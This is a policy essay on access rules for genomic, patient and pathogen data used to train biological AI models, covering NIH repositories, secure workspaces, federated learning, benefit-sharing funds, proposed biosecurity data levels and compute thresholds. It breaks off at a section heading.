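| Approval | The institution's signing official approves the request, then a committee of federal employees reviews it | The researcher proves their identity, completes training and signs a code of conduct |
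| Starting another project | The researcher sends the committee a new request | The researcher opens a new workspace and publishes a description of the work |
| Where the analysis happens | On a secure system that the researcher's institution chooses | In the programme's cloud workspace |
| What the researcher can take away | A copy of the data for a year, with the option to renew | Summary results that don't reveal groups of fewer than 20 people |

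Getting data from dbGaP has usually taken months. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, covered 80 users' first requests. Thirty users had the data in less than three months, and another 30 in three to four. A childhood-cancer team in California reported similar waits across several repositories in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019). A simple approval took two to three months and a complicated one up to six. Once the team had found a dataset, getting access and preparing the data for use took five or six months on average. In one case, the team waited a few months for a dataset that a study's author had recommended, then found that it contained whole genomes instead of measurements of gene activity. The right data were in another dataset, which was mislabeled.

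Those figures are old, and the process has improved a little. NIH (2026) describes a new application system that lets outside collaborators join one request instead of each submitting an identical one. Committee review may also no longer be the slowest step. NIH's *FITBIR Data Access Request* (2026) gives a usual review time of 15 to 20 working days for FITBIR, a repository of brain-injury data.

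All of Us is much faster for an individual. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 29 hours from registration to access. But researchers can register only after their institution has signed an agreement with the programme, which can take between a week and a year. According to the National Academies, 1,038 institutions had signed by December 2024, so many researchers can skip that wait. Researchers also save time on every later project, because the programme approves people rather than individual projects and audits the projects afterwards.

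Committees could use software to speed up their reviews. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that labels each dataset with the uses its donors agreed to, and each request with its purpose. A request for biomedical research, for example, fits a dataset whose donors agreed to any research. In a test, the software agreed with the committee on all 51 requests. With so few requests, it could still disagree about 6% of the time. Even so, committees could use it for the simple cases and spend their time on the rest.

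### When a trained model counts as a copy

A researcher can train a model in either system, but can't publish it in the usual way. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes generative models trained on controlled genomic data as derivatives of that data. Approved users may share such a model only with other approved users, and must delete it when the project closes.

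All of Us is stricter, and in early December 2026 it still barred researchers from exporting any model, generative or not, trained on individual participants' data. They can export models trained only on permitted summaries. The programme's earlier set of answers, All of Us Research Program's *Policy Questions*, encouraged researchers to share models inside the workspace, but the programme has since dropped that advice.

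These rules exist because large models can memorise their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, including names and phone numbers. A genome model might similarly reproduce a patient's rare mutations. The risk grows with the size of the model and the number of times it is trained on the same data, and developers who are short of data tend to repeat it.

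Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the model and adds random noise to each training update. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare mutations, whose signal is easily lost because few people have them.

The rules make base models much less useful. Many groups have built on ESM-2 because anyone can download it, and nobody could download a model that had to stay inside All of Us. A blanket ban also covers predictors with a few dozen parameters, which can memorise far less than models with billions. In May 2025, NIH asked for ideas on preventing leaks. A sensible next step would be to test each model for memorised records and release those that pass, although no test can prove that a model will never leak data.

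*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd 2026), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposes extending the All of Us design to agricultural, environmental and pathogen data. The National Academies think the design may be a poor example for data used to train AI, because researchers can't take trained models off the platform. Judd's proposal avoids much of this problem by keeping most data open and applying such controls only to sensitive records. For ordinary plant and soil data, a ban on exporting models would greatly limit how the models could be used without protecting anyone's privacy.

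### The Five Safes

The All of Us workspace is a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved users analyse data that they can't take away. Britain has several, and their operators usually plan them around the Five Safes, a set of questions that government statisticians devised in the early 2000s. A team at the University of Oxford and its partners built OpenSAFELY in 2020 to study the GP records of most people in England, and it is unusually strict on each of these questions.

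| Element | Question | OpenSAFELY's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | NHS England approves each project, and the public can see the list |
| Safe people | Will the users follow the rules? | Researchers need training and an agreement with their organisation |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent copying? | Records stay in the data centres that already hold them |
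| Safe data | How much could a user learn about one person? | Researchers write code using made-up records and never see the real ones |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Trained staff check tables and charts before release |

The system works well for statistics. Its first major study covered 17 million adults and nearly 11,000 deaths from COVID-19, and came out within months of the start of the pandemic.

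UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers, used to let approved researchers download copies. In 2024 it made its cloud platform the normal place to work with the data. Judd credits the biobank with more than 18,000 publications. But many of them relied on downloaded copies, so the number is better evidence for the value of linking good data and admitting many users than for the value of secure workspaces.

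Large models are hard to fit into the Five Safes. Staff can read a table of 50 numbers and spot a group so small that its members might be identified, but nobody can check 7 billion parameters that way. Developers also need to inspect odd examples and try again many times, which is slow if they never see the records.

A secure environment also does not ensure that patients have agreed to how their records are used. In 2025 researchers were training a model called Foresight inside NHS England's secure environment on records from 57 million people. Doctors' organisations objected that patients' GP records had been collected for research on COVID-19, and NHS England paused the work.

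### Paying for GPUs inside the secure area

If data can't leave the site where they are stored, the GPUs have to be there too. The All of Us release that Bick and colleagues describe contains 245,388 genomes of about 3 billion letters each, or 7.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> letters. By the 6ND rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on them once would take 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 14 times as much as the largest Evo 2. That would cost $59 million at the October price and 40% utilisation.

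Developers would have no good reason to do this, because any two people's genomes are about 99.9% the same. Training on the most informative 1% of the letters would cost about $590,000. But All of Us users have to pay the workspace's cloud rates once their starting credits run out, and they can't move the genomes to a public machine where they have free computing time.

Learned and colleagues faced this problem when a children's hospital moved its data to its own cloud. The first estimate for processing just under 900 samples there was more than $50,000, or about $56 a sample. The team would also have had to adapt its software. The team negotiated a lower price, but getting access took 12 months.

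A supercomputing centre can instead build a secure area of its own. Oak Ridge did this for protected health data, so a team can train language models on veterans' records using Frontier. The centre has to isolate the job, control who can log in and keep detailed records, which takes staff time.

### Sending the model to the data

Federated learning lets several institutions train one model without combining their records. Suppose Hospital A has 3,000 patients and Hospital B has 1,000, and they want to predict who will respond to a drug. A coordinator sends both hospitals the same starting model. One of its parameters, which starts at 1.00, might change like this:

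1. Hospital A trains the model on its own patients, and the parameter rises to 1.40.
2. Hospital B does the same, and the parameter falls to 0.60.
3. The hospitals send the coordinator their changes, +0.40 and −0.40, but no patient records.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, giving each hospital a weight equal to its number of patients.

new value = 1.00 + (3,000 × 0.40 − 1,000 × 0.40) ÷ 4,000 = 1.20

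The coordinator does this for every parameter, sends the new model back and starts another round. If each hospital made only one correction per round, using all its patients and the simplest training method, the result would be the same as training on the pooled records, because the weighted average of the two corrections would equal the correction for all 4,000 patients.

Such frequent exchanges are impractical for large models. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Evo 2 is about 81 gigabytes, so sending an update and receiving the new model over a 1-gigabit connection would take about 21 minutes. Arc's training run had roughly 550,000 batches, so exchanging updates after each one would add more than 20 years. For the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, an exchange would take only about 21 seconds.

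Hospitals therefore make many corrections between exchanges. Meanwhile, each copy becomes more closely fitted to its own hospital's patients, and the average of the copies may not work well for either hospital. Every hospital also needs GPUs, engineers and data in the same format, and the fastest has to wait for the slowest. If one hospital has mislabelled its samples, the others can't check its records to find out.

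The updates can leak information too. Researchers at MIT showed in 2019 that they could reconstruct some training images from updates alone. Networks can combine encrypted updates so that the coordinator sees only the total, but the finished model may still have memorised some of the training data.

The best direct comparison for a biological model comes from cancer proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins in tumours. In *Federated deep learning enables cancer subtyping by proteomics* (2025), a team led from the Children's Medical Research Institute in Sydney trained a model on 7,525 samples to recognise 14 types of cancer. On 625 samples held back for testing, the federated model did 43% better than models trained at single sites and matched one trained on pooled data. The team simulated the separate sites, so the test didn't include the delays and disagreements of a real network.

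Micah Sheller and colleagues (2018) found a similar result in an earlier test on brain scans. They trained models to outline tumours and scored how closely the outlines matched experts', with 1 as a perfect match. The federated model scored 0.852 and the model trained on pooled scans scored 0.862. This small loss is acceptable if the hospitals could never have pooled their scans.

Companies can use the same approach with trade secrets. In a European project called MELLODDY, ten drug companies trained models on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements of how small molecules behave, about 100 times as many as ChEMBL holds. Every company's predictions improved, though with diminishing returns as the data grew. The companies couldn't compare the results with pooled training, because none would have handed over its data. An obvious next step would be to train on their unpublished protein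 structures.

Confidential computing addresses a different risk, that the computer's owner might read the data. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but software has to decrypt them before using them. A confidential processor decrypts them only in a sealed area, and first gives the data's owner proof of which program is running there. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode, which slowed most queries by less than 7% in tests with language models in 2024. Training on many GPUs may slow down more, because they exchange so much data. The hospital still has to trust the chip maker, and the trained model can still memorise records.

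### Limits by country

Since 4 April 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). The ban depends on where the institution is, so it doesn't exclude a Chinese citizen at an American university.

A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month also covers private companies. It restricts deals that would give these countries access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, even if the company has removed the names. In October 2025 NIH extended its restrictions to blood and tissue samples, with narrow exceptions, according to UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)*. Without this change, a laboratory could still have sent a sample abroad for sequencing.

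The best argument for the ban is that NIH relies on contracts to stop researchers from passing on data they have downloaded, and a contract offers little protection if a foreign government can demand the files and no local court will intervene. An intelligence service could use health and genetic records to identify people or put pressure on them. However, NIH's notices don't describe a case in which this has happened. The argument is also weaker for workspaces that block downloads, but the ban covers those too.

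Nobody seems to have measured how much research the country ban has prevented. The evidence is clearer on how the accompanying security rules have affected American laboratories. Since 25 January 2025, new and renewed dbGaP requests have required computer systems that meet the federal standard NIST SP 800-171, and UCSD's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* tells researchers that the university can't approve a request until their system complies. Wake Forest University's medical researchers temporarily lost access to dbGaP and similar repositories in October 2025. Their institution still had to put 110 security controls in place, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). Compliance is harder to afford for a small college with one geneticist than for a large university, which can spread the cost over hundreds of projects.

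The repositories must also meet new standards. NIH (2025) lets those that can't comply move their data to one that can. Such moves could improve security and reduce the number of different application forms, but a small repository may lose the specialists who understand its data.

Controlled access may also spread to more kinds of data. In December 2025 NIH proposed a policy that would cover human "omics" data (such as measurements of gene or protein activity), facial images and individual results from clinical trials, according to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*. How NIH defines "omics" matters to developers of cell models, because they depend on combining open measurements from many donors and could face a separate application for each new dataset.

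### Paying countries for genetic sequences

The rules on wildlife and microbes are more about money than secrecy. Under the Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014, a country can require foreign researchers to get permission before using its genetic resources and to share any benefits. The system was designed for physical samples, but once a sequence is in a public database, a company can make the DNA without visiting the country. Countries have long disagreed about whether the company then owes anything.

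Separate agreements would not work for a model like Evo 2, which learned from the DNA of thousands of species, because nobody can tell how much the DNA from any one country contributed to a useful prediction. Because of this kind of problem, countries agreed in 2022 to set up a common fund. They settled how it would work at a 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, and the Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

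Under the 2024 terms, companies in industries that rely on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. The terms cover companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. Universities and public databases don't have to pay, and the sequences stay open.

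A company with $1 billion in revenue and $200 million in profit would pay $1 million at the revenue rate or $2 million at the profit rate. The revenue rate is cheaper for any company that keeps more than a tenth of its revenue as profit, as many large drug companies do.

But the payments are voluntary unless a country makes them law, and the United States, home to many of the largest users, has never joined the underlying treaty. No company had contributed when the fund opened. A company that pays gains no advantage over a competitor that doesn't, and much the same is true of a country that helps pay for a free database.

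A separate treaty on the high seas, which came into force in January 2026, covers sequences from marine life beyond national waters. Its wealthier members pay into a fund each year, so it depends less on voluntary payments from companies. Seawater is a common source of metagenomic data, and researchers can still train models on the sequences the treaty covers.

Sharing benefits with the countries that supply samples is partly a matter of fairness, since many of the countries with the most species are poor and have earned little from products based on those species. Countries that expect nothing in return may also stop letting researchers collect samples. Basecamp Research, which developed EDEN, signs benefit-sharing agreements with the countries where it works.

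The older permit system has probably slowed some research. In 2018 the Indian entomologist Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues complained in *Science* that it was obstructing basic studies of biodiversity, and more than 170 scientists from 35 countries signed in support. The signatures show how strongly researchers felt, but not how many projects they gave up. A small charge on large companies would do much less harm than requiring a permit for each sequence, because a student could still download everything and start training the same day.

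## Restricting pathogen data for biosecurity

Access committees and secure workspaces mostly protect the people whose data are being shared. Some biosecurity researchers want to use the same methods to restrict certain data about pathogens, the viruses and other microbes that cause disease. They worry that a model trained on those data could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

The best-known proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in February. It proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. More than 100 researchers had endorsed a broader appeal against harmful uses of AI in biology, which included a call for some system of data access control. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) overstated the proposal's support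 by reporting that they had endorsed the proposal itself. Four of the proposal's twelve authors had joined the appeal.

### Why start with the data

A biological model is good at what its training data cover, as AlphaFold and the cell models show. Building a model with a particular ability therefore requires the right kind of data, as well as processors and some programming skill.

Pathogen data are usually harder to get than computing power or software. GPU time for training a small genome model is cheap, and much of the software is free, but producing new pathogen data takes a specialised laboratory and trained staff. According to the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a small number of laboratories hold most of the data on pathogens' sequences and functions. A government could supervise those laboratories much more easily than everyone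 who can rent a GPU.

Most other ideas for making AI safer apply later, when a developer chooses the training data, guards the finished weights or trains the model to refuse certain requests. Every developer has to take those precautions separately, but a rule on data applies once, at the source. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) found little earlier work on controlling data before developers can get them. Their workshop paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out the proposal in more detail.

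One exception they cite is *Data and AI-Enabled Biological Design*, a 2025 paper by Allison Berke and colleagues from RAND, an American research organisation. It covers the risks of biological training data and how governments might manage them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues take from it a division of training data into sequences, structures, and measurements of what those sequences and structures do. Sequences and structures are mostly public already, so a rule on new data would protect less there. Berke and another RAND author, Toby Webster, also helped write the workshop paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

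For now, developers decide for themselves whether to exclude pathogen data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote both 2026 papers, told Axios that some voluntarily leave out virus data but have to guess which data are risky because no expert guidance exists.

The danger is still mostly a forecast. Steph Guerra, who led a later RAND report, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). AI models have designed working viruses, but only ones that infect bacteria. Pannu replies to doubters that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI could do, and that nobody can take data back once it is published. These are good reasons to prepare rules early, but they don't show that any particular dataset is dangerous.

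### Five levels and a new board

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them. The name is based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling microbes, but the two scales are otherwise unconnected, so data at the third level need not come from a laboratory at the third level.

| Level | How a researcher would get the data | Examples of safeguards |
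|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Freely, as now | None required |
| BDL-1 | Through managed access | Records of who used the data, and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | After a check of identity and credentials | Physical security keys, and hidden marks that help trace a leaked copy |
| BDL-3 | After approval of the particular use | Analysis inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | After prior screening | The same, with stricter identity checks and fuller records |

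The vast majority of biological data would be at BDL-0. In the *Science* version, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe it, each level would add safeguards to those of the level below, and at the top level the government would also review results and tightly control any model trained on the data.

Some of the safeguards need more work before a database could rely on them. Software can look for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden jump in downloads, but nobody has good records of normal behaviour to compare it with. Suppose 5,000 people use a database and the software wrongly flags 1% of them each month. Staff would have to investigate 50 honest scientists a month, possibly for years, before they found a dishonest one. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting fake records that reveal an intruder who opens them, but if one got into an honest team's training set, the model would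 learn from false data.

They want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the classification rules, and a laboratory would then follow these steps:

1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist works out their level, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.
2. An institutional or regional committee checks the decision by a guaranteed deadline.
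3. For the most worrying kinds of experiment, the Board or some of its members carry out the review.
4. A scientist who disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

Deciding before an experiment whether to restrict its data avoids a problem the US government had in 2011. Its biosecurity advisers asked two journals to leave details out of two bird flu studies, but officials had no practical way to give the full papers only to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the advisers supported publishing revised versions.

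The deadlines and appeals also draw on experience with dbGaP, where requests for patient data have often taken months and researchers have found it difficult or impossible to appeal. The Board would be separate from NIH because an agency that funds research is not well placed to judge its risks. The rules would also cover scientists at companies, unlike the many American research rules that apply only to people with government grants.

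Bloomfield and colleagues want rules clear enough that scientists don't have to argue over them. They criticise existing policies for asking whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because people will answer differently. But their own draft defines each restricted level as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They acknowledge that the Board would have to replace this with objective definitions, such as a list of virus families and a minimum quantity of data. Until those definitions exist, it is hard to say how many laboratories the rules would affect.

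### What ESM3 and Evo 2 lost

The best evidence that withholding data limits a model comes from two developers that excluded viral data from their own training sets. EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of the training data for a version of its protein model ESM3, and that version did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

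Both models remained useful for other work despite the exclusions. Arc kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect only bacteria, in the training data, and researchers later used Evo 2 to design working ones, which doctors may one day use against antibiotic-resistant infections. A developer can therefore exclude a broad category of data and still have a model that performs well in a related field.

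Both results are about what a model can't do when its developer has withheld the data. The exclusion may not last once the developer publishes the weights, because others can then change the model. This is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues also want to control the data, which they argue would make it safer to publish models openly. If they are right, biologists outside virology could benefit from the restrictions, since developers would have less reason to keep general-purpose models closed.

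The tests also don't measure how much protection the exclusions provided. A lower score on a virus benchmark shows that a model is less capable at tasks involving viruses, but not that a model trained without the exclusions could have helped anyone cause an outbreak. Causing one would also take laboratory skill, materials and a good deal of trial and error.

### The National Academies' objection

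In 2025 the National Academies argued against restricting large amounts of training data. Researchers can rarely tell which features of the data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, so they can't identify in advance a few items whose removal would prevent dangerous predictions but preserve useful ones.

Some vaccines use a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into the body's cells, and their makers need to be sure that this virus won't cause disease. A model that can recognise a harmless virus must have learned something about what makes other viruses harmful. If a developer removes the data it learned this from, the model may also lose its ability to recognise harmless viruses.

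The main alternative is to remove data in bulk. The National Academies consider this impractical because the most competitive models are built on enormous general datasets, and they think it is more likely to hinder research. Bulk removal could also weaken defences against disease, since good data help scientists detect outbreaks and design treatments faster, and virologists who lose useful predictions as a result are quite likely to be working on vaccines.

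The National Academies would rather watch for new datasets. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) explains that models can't acquire an ability without suitable data, so a large new dataset is an early sign of what they may soon be able to do. Watching places almost no burden on researchers and doesn't require anyone to guess years ahead. However, a dataset may already be public by the time officials notice it, and then they can only try to control the models.

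### Whether a narrow rule for new data answers it

Much of the objection is to deleting data, which the BDL proposal wouldn't do. Approved researchers could still train on restricted data, so a team checking a vaccine's safety could apply for access rather than go without the data. The Board would restrict results from certain kinds of experiment, accepting that some would be harmless, so it wouldn't have to identify individual dangerous items.

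Approved access is still less useful than open access. In the secure environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, researchers could not take away the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data, so other laboratories could not build on it. The same is true of models trained inside All of Us. Virologists would probably have general models that contain little information about the viruses they study, and a few specialised models that require a login.

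The proposal does less to answer the objection that risky data are hard to define. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data. They also assume that measurements of how viruses function matter more than sequences, because biology is too complicated to predict function from sequence. But they concede that several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces) from sequences alone. They say the framework would need revision if large models can learn enough from sequences.

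This concession affects the whole case for a narrow rule. Sequences are the most plentiful and most widely shared kind of biological data. If they were enough to give a model dangerous abilities, a government could either keep its narrow rule and miss the main source of risk, or extend strict controls to much of virology, which would be very close to the bulk restriction that the National Academies opposed. The results from ESM3 and Evo 2 don't help settle this. They show that viral sequences and proteins affect a model's abilities, but they don't show that functional measurements affect them more.

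A developer could test whether withholding data limits what a model can do by training several copies of a small model, leaving a different kind of data out of each, and comparing their abilities. Using only data on viruses that infect bacteria would avoid creating the ability that the restrictions are meant to prevent, though the results might not fully apply to other viruses. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls*, a short proposal from an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, argues that restrictions could gain meaningful time but that nobody is doing the work to confirm it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their own levels as hypotheses. Controls that slow research should have better evidence behind them, at least before they become permanent.

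### Vaccines in the first weeks of an outbreak

Restrictions would do the most harm when a new disease is spreading and scientists everywhere need the same data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, though someone would still have to decide when an outbreak has become significant.

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, Turner (2026) applies the exception to the start of that pandemic. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, admires the proposal but doubts that a committee could have acted quickly enough. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and Moderna finalized the sequence for its vaccine three days later. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.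 If the exception had depended on one of those announcements, the data would have stayed restricted for 20 or 61 days after the genome's publication.

The genome itself would probably have been in a lower level, where researchers only have to register and accept monitoring. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, is a precedent. It became the main source for tracking COVID-19 variants even though its users have to identify themselves and accept conditions. But an appeals process matters too. In 2023 GISAID temporarily suspended scientists who had analysed sequences from the Wuhan market linked to many of the first known cases, and they had no independent body to appeal to.

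The laboratory studies that followed the genome would have been a bigger problem because, Turner thinks, many could have fallen into the upper levels. A panel would have had to judge a virus that nobody yet understood. It might also have had to consider related viruses, since an exception for the pathogen behind the outbreak wouldn't automatically cover them. Several COVID-19 vaccines, for example, use a method of stabilising a viral protein that scientists had worked out years earlier on a related coronavirus.

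The government could make the exception automatic, ending restrictions when a health agency confirms that a new virus is spreading between people. That would be fast, but it would sometimes permanently release sensitive data because of an outbreak that soon died out. A better solution is to approve vaccine developers and public health laboratories in advance, so that they have access from the first day without waiting for a panel. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend fast routes of this kind for accredited researchers. With advance approval in place, the exception would matter mainly to laboratories that nobody had thought to approve, of which there were many in 2020.

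### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Small laboratories would find compliance hardest to afford, as with NIH's security rules for patient data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform, because such systems are expensive and need enough processors to train AI models. User fees could then support its running costs. The fees would need a cap or a discount so that small laboratories that pass every security check can afford access.

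Career incentives are another difficulty. Drawing on experience of university promotion committees, Turner (2026) writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* that they took years to start giving credit for open software and mostly won't count a tool released under restrictions as a contribution. They are likely to treat restricted datasets the same way. A young scientist choosing between two projects would then have a reason to avoid the one whose results few people are allowed to see, even if it is more useful for public health.

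According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), the *Science* article says that governments should make sure biosecurity rules don't exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. This will take deliberate effort. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) point out in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* that most of the data in the upper levels come from the United States. A virologist in Kenya or Vietnam would therefore have to apply to an American system and prove their identity and affiliation to officials who may never have heard of their institution.

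Countries that supply pathogen samples can also withhold them. Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to the WHO's laboratories in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Countries didn't agree until 2011 on rules that linked sharing samples to receiving a share of the benefits. If a country has to ask permission to see the results from samples it sent abroad, it may stop sending them, and the world would get later warning of new diseases. Scientists from countries that supply samples should at least have a guaranteed right to data about those samples and seats on the committees that decide who else gets access.

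### Data already public, and data made abroad

The proposal covers only new data, because a government can't recall files that thousands of people have copied. Excluding older data makes the rule easier to enforce and spares existing databases from sorting through decades of entries. It also means the rule can only slow future gains, not reduce what models can learn today.

How much it slows them depends on what the new data add. In Spinner and colleagues' comparison, extra protein sequences helped much less than laboratory measurements did. If the same is true of pathogen data, restricting new sequences would achieve little and delay many researchers somewhat. That would favour very light controls on sequences, or none, and strict controls on a small number of experiments. But the comparison used a small model and mostly ordinary proteins, so it is weak evidence about what a much larger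 model could do with viruses.

A rule in one country also has little effect if laboratories elsewhere publish similar data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar. They expect that countries can agree on this, as they did on sharing Human Genome Project data, because no government gains from the spread of dangerous abilities.

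An agreement to restrict pathogen data would be harder to maintain than the agreement to publish the human genome. Publishing the genome gave every country free data, and a country that broke the agreement would have taken little away from the others. Restrictions hinder each country's scientists, while the safety benefit is worldwide and a single large data producer can undo much of it by publishing. Governments may also suspect that security is an excuse for keeping valuable data from competitors. This suspicion would be reasonable if the United States put its pathogen controls into the same rules it uses to compete with China.

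The concentration of laboratories makes the data easier to restrict, however. If most of the sensitive data come from the United States, American rules could have a large effect for some years without a treaty, and they would give other countries a working system to copy or join. This advantage would shrink as more countries built their own laboratories.

### What governments have done

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, the United States had no federal system for judging the biosecurity risks of training data. They want Congress to create a central office for biological data, which the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has also recommended, and to require developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose which categories of biological data they trained on. They also want NIH, the standards agency NIST and the security agencies to agree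 on risk levels for data, and the Commerce Department to consider export controls on some datasets.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses a second RAND report, published the same month, which treats data as one part of a wider defence. According to Axios, that report contains nine measures, including better detection of misuse and better preparation for outbreaks. Guerra, its lead author, wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. Combining new data projects with tiered access makes sense because building access rules in from the start costs much less than adding them to an old database.

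The government has so far regulated the tools and experiments that produce biological data rather than the data itself. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put export controls on some advanced laboratory instruments to limit the datasets that rival countries could produce with them. In July 2026 the Trump administration replaced earlier rules on high-risk biological research with a single policy based on the possible consequences of an experiment rather than a short list of pathogens, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. Officials and institutions have to assess the risk before the government awards any money. The policy can prevent data from being produced by stopping an experiment, but the review happens too early to settle who may train a model on the results if the experiment goes ahead.

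The U.S. Congress has mostly been trying to make data easier to combine. The pending Web of Biological Data bill would give the Secretary of Energy a year to submit a plan for the Web. If the plan leaves out access levels for the few datasets that need them, the Web will make sensitive data easier to find and combine along with the rest.

If Congress doesn't create a Pathogen Data Board, NIH could attach similar conditions to its grants. Bloomfield and colleagues regard this as a stopgap, because it would leave out companies and privately funded laboratories. NIH could also use it to try the system on a small scale, applying draft rules to a few types of experiment for two years and publishing how long the reviews took and how many scientists gave up. The conditions could then end automatically unless tests had shown that the restricted data make a real difference to what models can do.

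## Restricting or attaching conditions to computing power

A government can usually find out who runs a large group of GPUs, but it can't recall pathogen data that people have already copied. Few companies make the chips, and few organisations own thousands of them. The 2,048 H100s that Arc used for Evo 2 draw about 1.4 megawatts at full load, before cooling, so they have to be in a data centre. The owner can also refuse a customer or set conditions.

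Regulators can also estimate the computing power for a training run in advance, because the developer knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will involve, which is enough to calculate the approximate FLOP. Nobody can test what a model can do until at least some of the training is done. Several governments therefore use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

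### The 2023 rule for biological models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data". According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the reports had to cover the developer's plans, its protection of the model's weights and its tests for dangerous abilities. The order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

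The biology threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP was a thousand times lower than the general one, but most biologists would never have reached it. At 40% utilisation and the October 2026 price, that much computation takes about $190,000 of H100 time. A laboratory with eight H100s would need a year to complete it.

The table shows where some known models fall. The figures for AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion come from Rivera's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2025). The figure for RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor, comes from *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023).

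| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Position under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Above the line, but Arc released it a month after the rescission |
| EDEN | 1.95 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Above the line, but announced in 2026 |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Above the line |
| xTrimo | 6.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Above the line, but Chinese developers trained it before the order |
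| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Above the line, if the rule covered models that learn from structures |
| Galactica | More than 10<sup>23</sup> | Probably exempt, because it learned mostly from text |
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Far below |
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Far below |
| DNABERT | About 10<sup>20</sup> | Far below |

ESM3 was therefore the only clear case during the order's lifetime. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* counted three public models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but the other two were xTrimo and Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022.

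Galactica's probable exemption points to a gap in the wording. Epoch AI notes that a general model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens, while the main public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. At roughly 200 amino acids each, those sequences come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the training data. A developer could have included all of them without training "primarily" on biology, and the model would also have stayed below the general threshold. A rule based on the amount of biological data, rather than its share, would have closed this gap.

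### Current thresholds and the bills in Congress

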